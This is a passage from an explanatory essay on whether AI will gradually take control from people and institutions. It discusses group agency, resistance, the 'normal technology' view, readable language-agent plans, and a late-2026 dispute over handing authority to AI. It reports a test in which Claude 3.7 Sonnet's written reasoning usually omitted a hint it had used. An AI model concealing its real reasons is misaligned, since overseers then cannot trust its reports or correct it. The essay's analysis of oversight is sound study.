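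People have also regained some control over trading programs. After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators made exchanges pause trading in shares whose prices move too fast. The programs still trade far faster than anyone can follow, but a rule that people chose limits the damage.

Ranking formulas and trading programs, like the Dutch fraud scores, show that AI can take some control away from people even when it lacks language ability. But these programs can't draft a budget or answer a constituent's letter. Kulveit and colleagues note that algorithms for recommendation, trading and logistics still make only a small share of economic decisions. To replace people across nearly all institutions at once, AI would need language ability, which most office jobs require.

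### Companies that decide against their own directors

People have lived with non-human decision-makers, such as companies, churches and states, for centuries. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that organised groups and AI systems raise similar problems, because both can pursue goals and affect the world without being human.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have shown that a company is more than its members acting together. Three directors agree to close a factory if it is losing money and can't be fixed.

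| | Losing money? | Beyond fixing? | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each reason and acts on the results, the company closes a factory that two of its three directors would have kept open. The board has good reason to vote this way, since a company that has to explain itself to courts and investors needs its decisions to fit its stated reasons. But the outcome then depends more on the voting procedure than on what the directors want.

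Chin and colleagues similarly say that organised groups can set goals and be in control, and that people were losing control, as the paper defines it, long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a description of corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose", and cite the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying as an example of how pursuing that purpose can affect public policy.

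This history is partly reassuring. Governments have learned to restrain companies with audits, liability and competition law, and could apply much of this to AI. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has taken on liability for them. But the tobacco companies depended on thousands of employees, some of whom leaked documents, and a company run by AI agents might have nobody inside it to do that.

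### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up the slide, such as AI companies lobbying for more AI, but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People have historically fought over new technologies, and expectations alone can start such a fight. Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over might strike, riot or elect a government that bans it, well before AI could take over. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity.

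This is a good objection to the word "gradual" and to any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it is less good as reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken people's means of resisting, such as strikes and taxes. A general strike works only while employers still need the strikers, so people would have to react early, when the harm was still mostly a forecast.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues rely on institutions being healthy enough today to correct their own mistakes. It asks whether a society that already has a weaker grasp of the facts could recognise the problem and coordinate against it. If this is right, AI has less control to take away than their scenario assumes, but people are also less able to defend the control they have.

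### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think people have to lose control to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to find uses for them and reorganise. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people can limit how much of it they give a system, however capable it becomes.

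They agree that having a human approve every decision is not a solution, because the human either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a competitor who skips the step. They prefer regular audits, automatic cut-offs when a system crosses a limit, access restricted to what each system needs, and reversible actions. The council's LLM could then file residents' letters but not delete them.

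Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence and fell behind.

That example works because everyone can see a car crash. If an AI slowly changes whom a government listens to, nothing so visible happens, and the company that supplied it may be making more money than ever. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently from cars, in that harms were hard to trace to the product, market forces were arguably insufficient, and regulators were slow to act. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe looks more like social media. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power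 and democratic backsliding among AI's serious risks, though they think these are unlikely to be existential.

They also predicted that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since been more persuasive than debating champions and professional canvassers. But the people being persuaded only had to change an opinion or give away part of £1, so the results don't really test the prediction.

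*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, says that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Recent evidence of how quickly work is being handed to AI is a bigger problem for the essay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That handover took a few years.

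Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that an AI company is an unusual case. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow change even if AI improves rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie in laws and organisations. Programming has fewer of these obstacles than most work, and a programmer can test code by running it, whereas a benefits office has no comparably quick way to check whether it was right to refuse a claim. Still, the 90% figure shows that people will delegate very quickly where nothing holds them back, so the slowness of other institutions provides much of the protection against losing control.

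### Agents whose plans people can read

Skill with language might even make AI easier to control. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, discuss agents that think by repeatedly calling an LLM and that store their goals in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes early examples in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had files recording its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in words, and decided what to do by observing, reflecting and planning. A person can read such files to find out what an agent plans to do. If a council's agent has written "close the pool to save money", a councillor can read that and change it.

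Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the rise of these agents should lower our estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by a factor of about ten. On their view, the language ability that worries Harari also lets people understand and direct the agents.

The argument depends on the file honestly recording why the agent acts. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) warned that agents need incentives to give true explanations, and that working out what happens inside them is probably as hard as for other AI systems. In a 2025 test, Anthropic researchers gave models exam questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A written plan is still better evidence than no plan, particularly for long tasks in which the agent has to consult its own notes, but it seems too weak to support a claim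 of a tenfold reduction in risk.

Competition is a problem here as well. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument online, a reader asked whether such a design would be too slow to compete and how it would lead to lasting safety. If agents work faster without writing their plans in English, companies will be tempted to let them skip that step.

Another philosopher, Yum, objected that agents that do as they are told would also be more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI system. That reply is fair, but it means the argument offers little reassurance about gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues say could happen while every system follows its instructions. People would also have to read the agents' plans, and a council with 30 agents that each wrote 40 pages of notes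 a day would have 1,200 pages to read each day.

### The November 2026 dispute

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, think humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this account. A spokesperson said that Amodei has consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*.

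Two executives at rival companies had already taken the opposite position, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei called the idea that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd". In the statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. He writes that even if they were right, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency. Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek. The Straits Times reports that Amodei told The New York Times in February that in life-critical cases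 "we really want to turn it over" to AI. It also reports that he predicted in 2024 that AI systems would be leaders who order humans around.

Amodei says people confuse AI running the world with AI doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That explanation makes the February remark consistent with his denial, though a prediction about AI leaders is harder to explain as a remark about tasks. The distinction is sound for cars but much less clear for governing, which consists of thousands of tasks like summarising letters, assessing claims and drafting rules. A government could delegate each of these for good reasons without ever deciding to let AI govern.

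His critics face the same difficulty. Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which lists the erosion of control as a danger but also calls the careful integration of AI into military command increasingly essential to a state's strength. Both may be true, which is why competition is so hard to resist. Amodei complained that some chief executives who say AI should be just a tool aren't doing anything different in their products. This quarrel, so far mostly verbal, is a mild example of the opposition that Jedlička says the scenarios leave out.

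On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out a plan for Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

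An international agreement is a sensible response to competition, since Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to fail if only a few countries adopt them. Its value would depend on how it defined keeping control. If a human signature were enough, officials could comply without reading what they signed. The independent checks could achieve more if inspectors planted bad recommendations to see whether officials caught them, and switched off a department's AI for a week to see whether its staff could still do the work.
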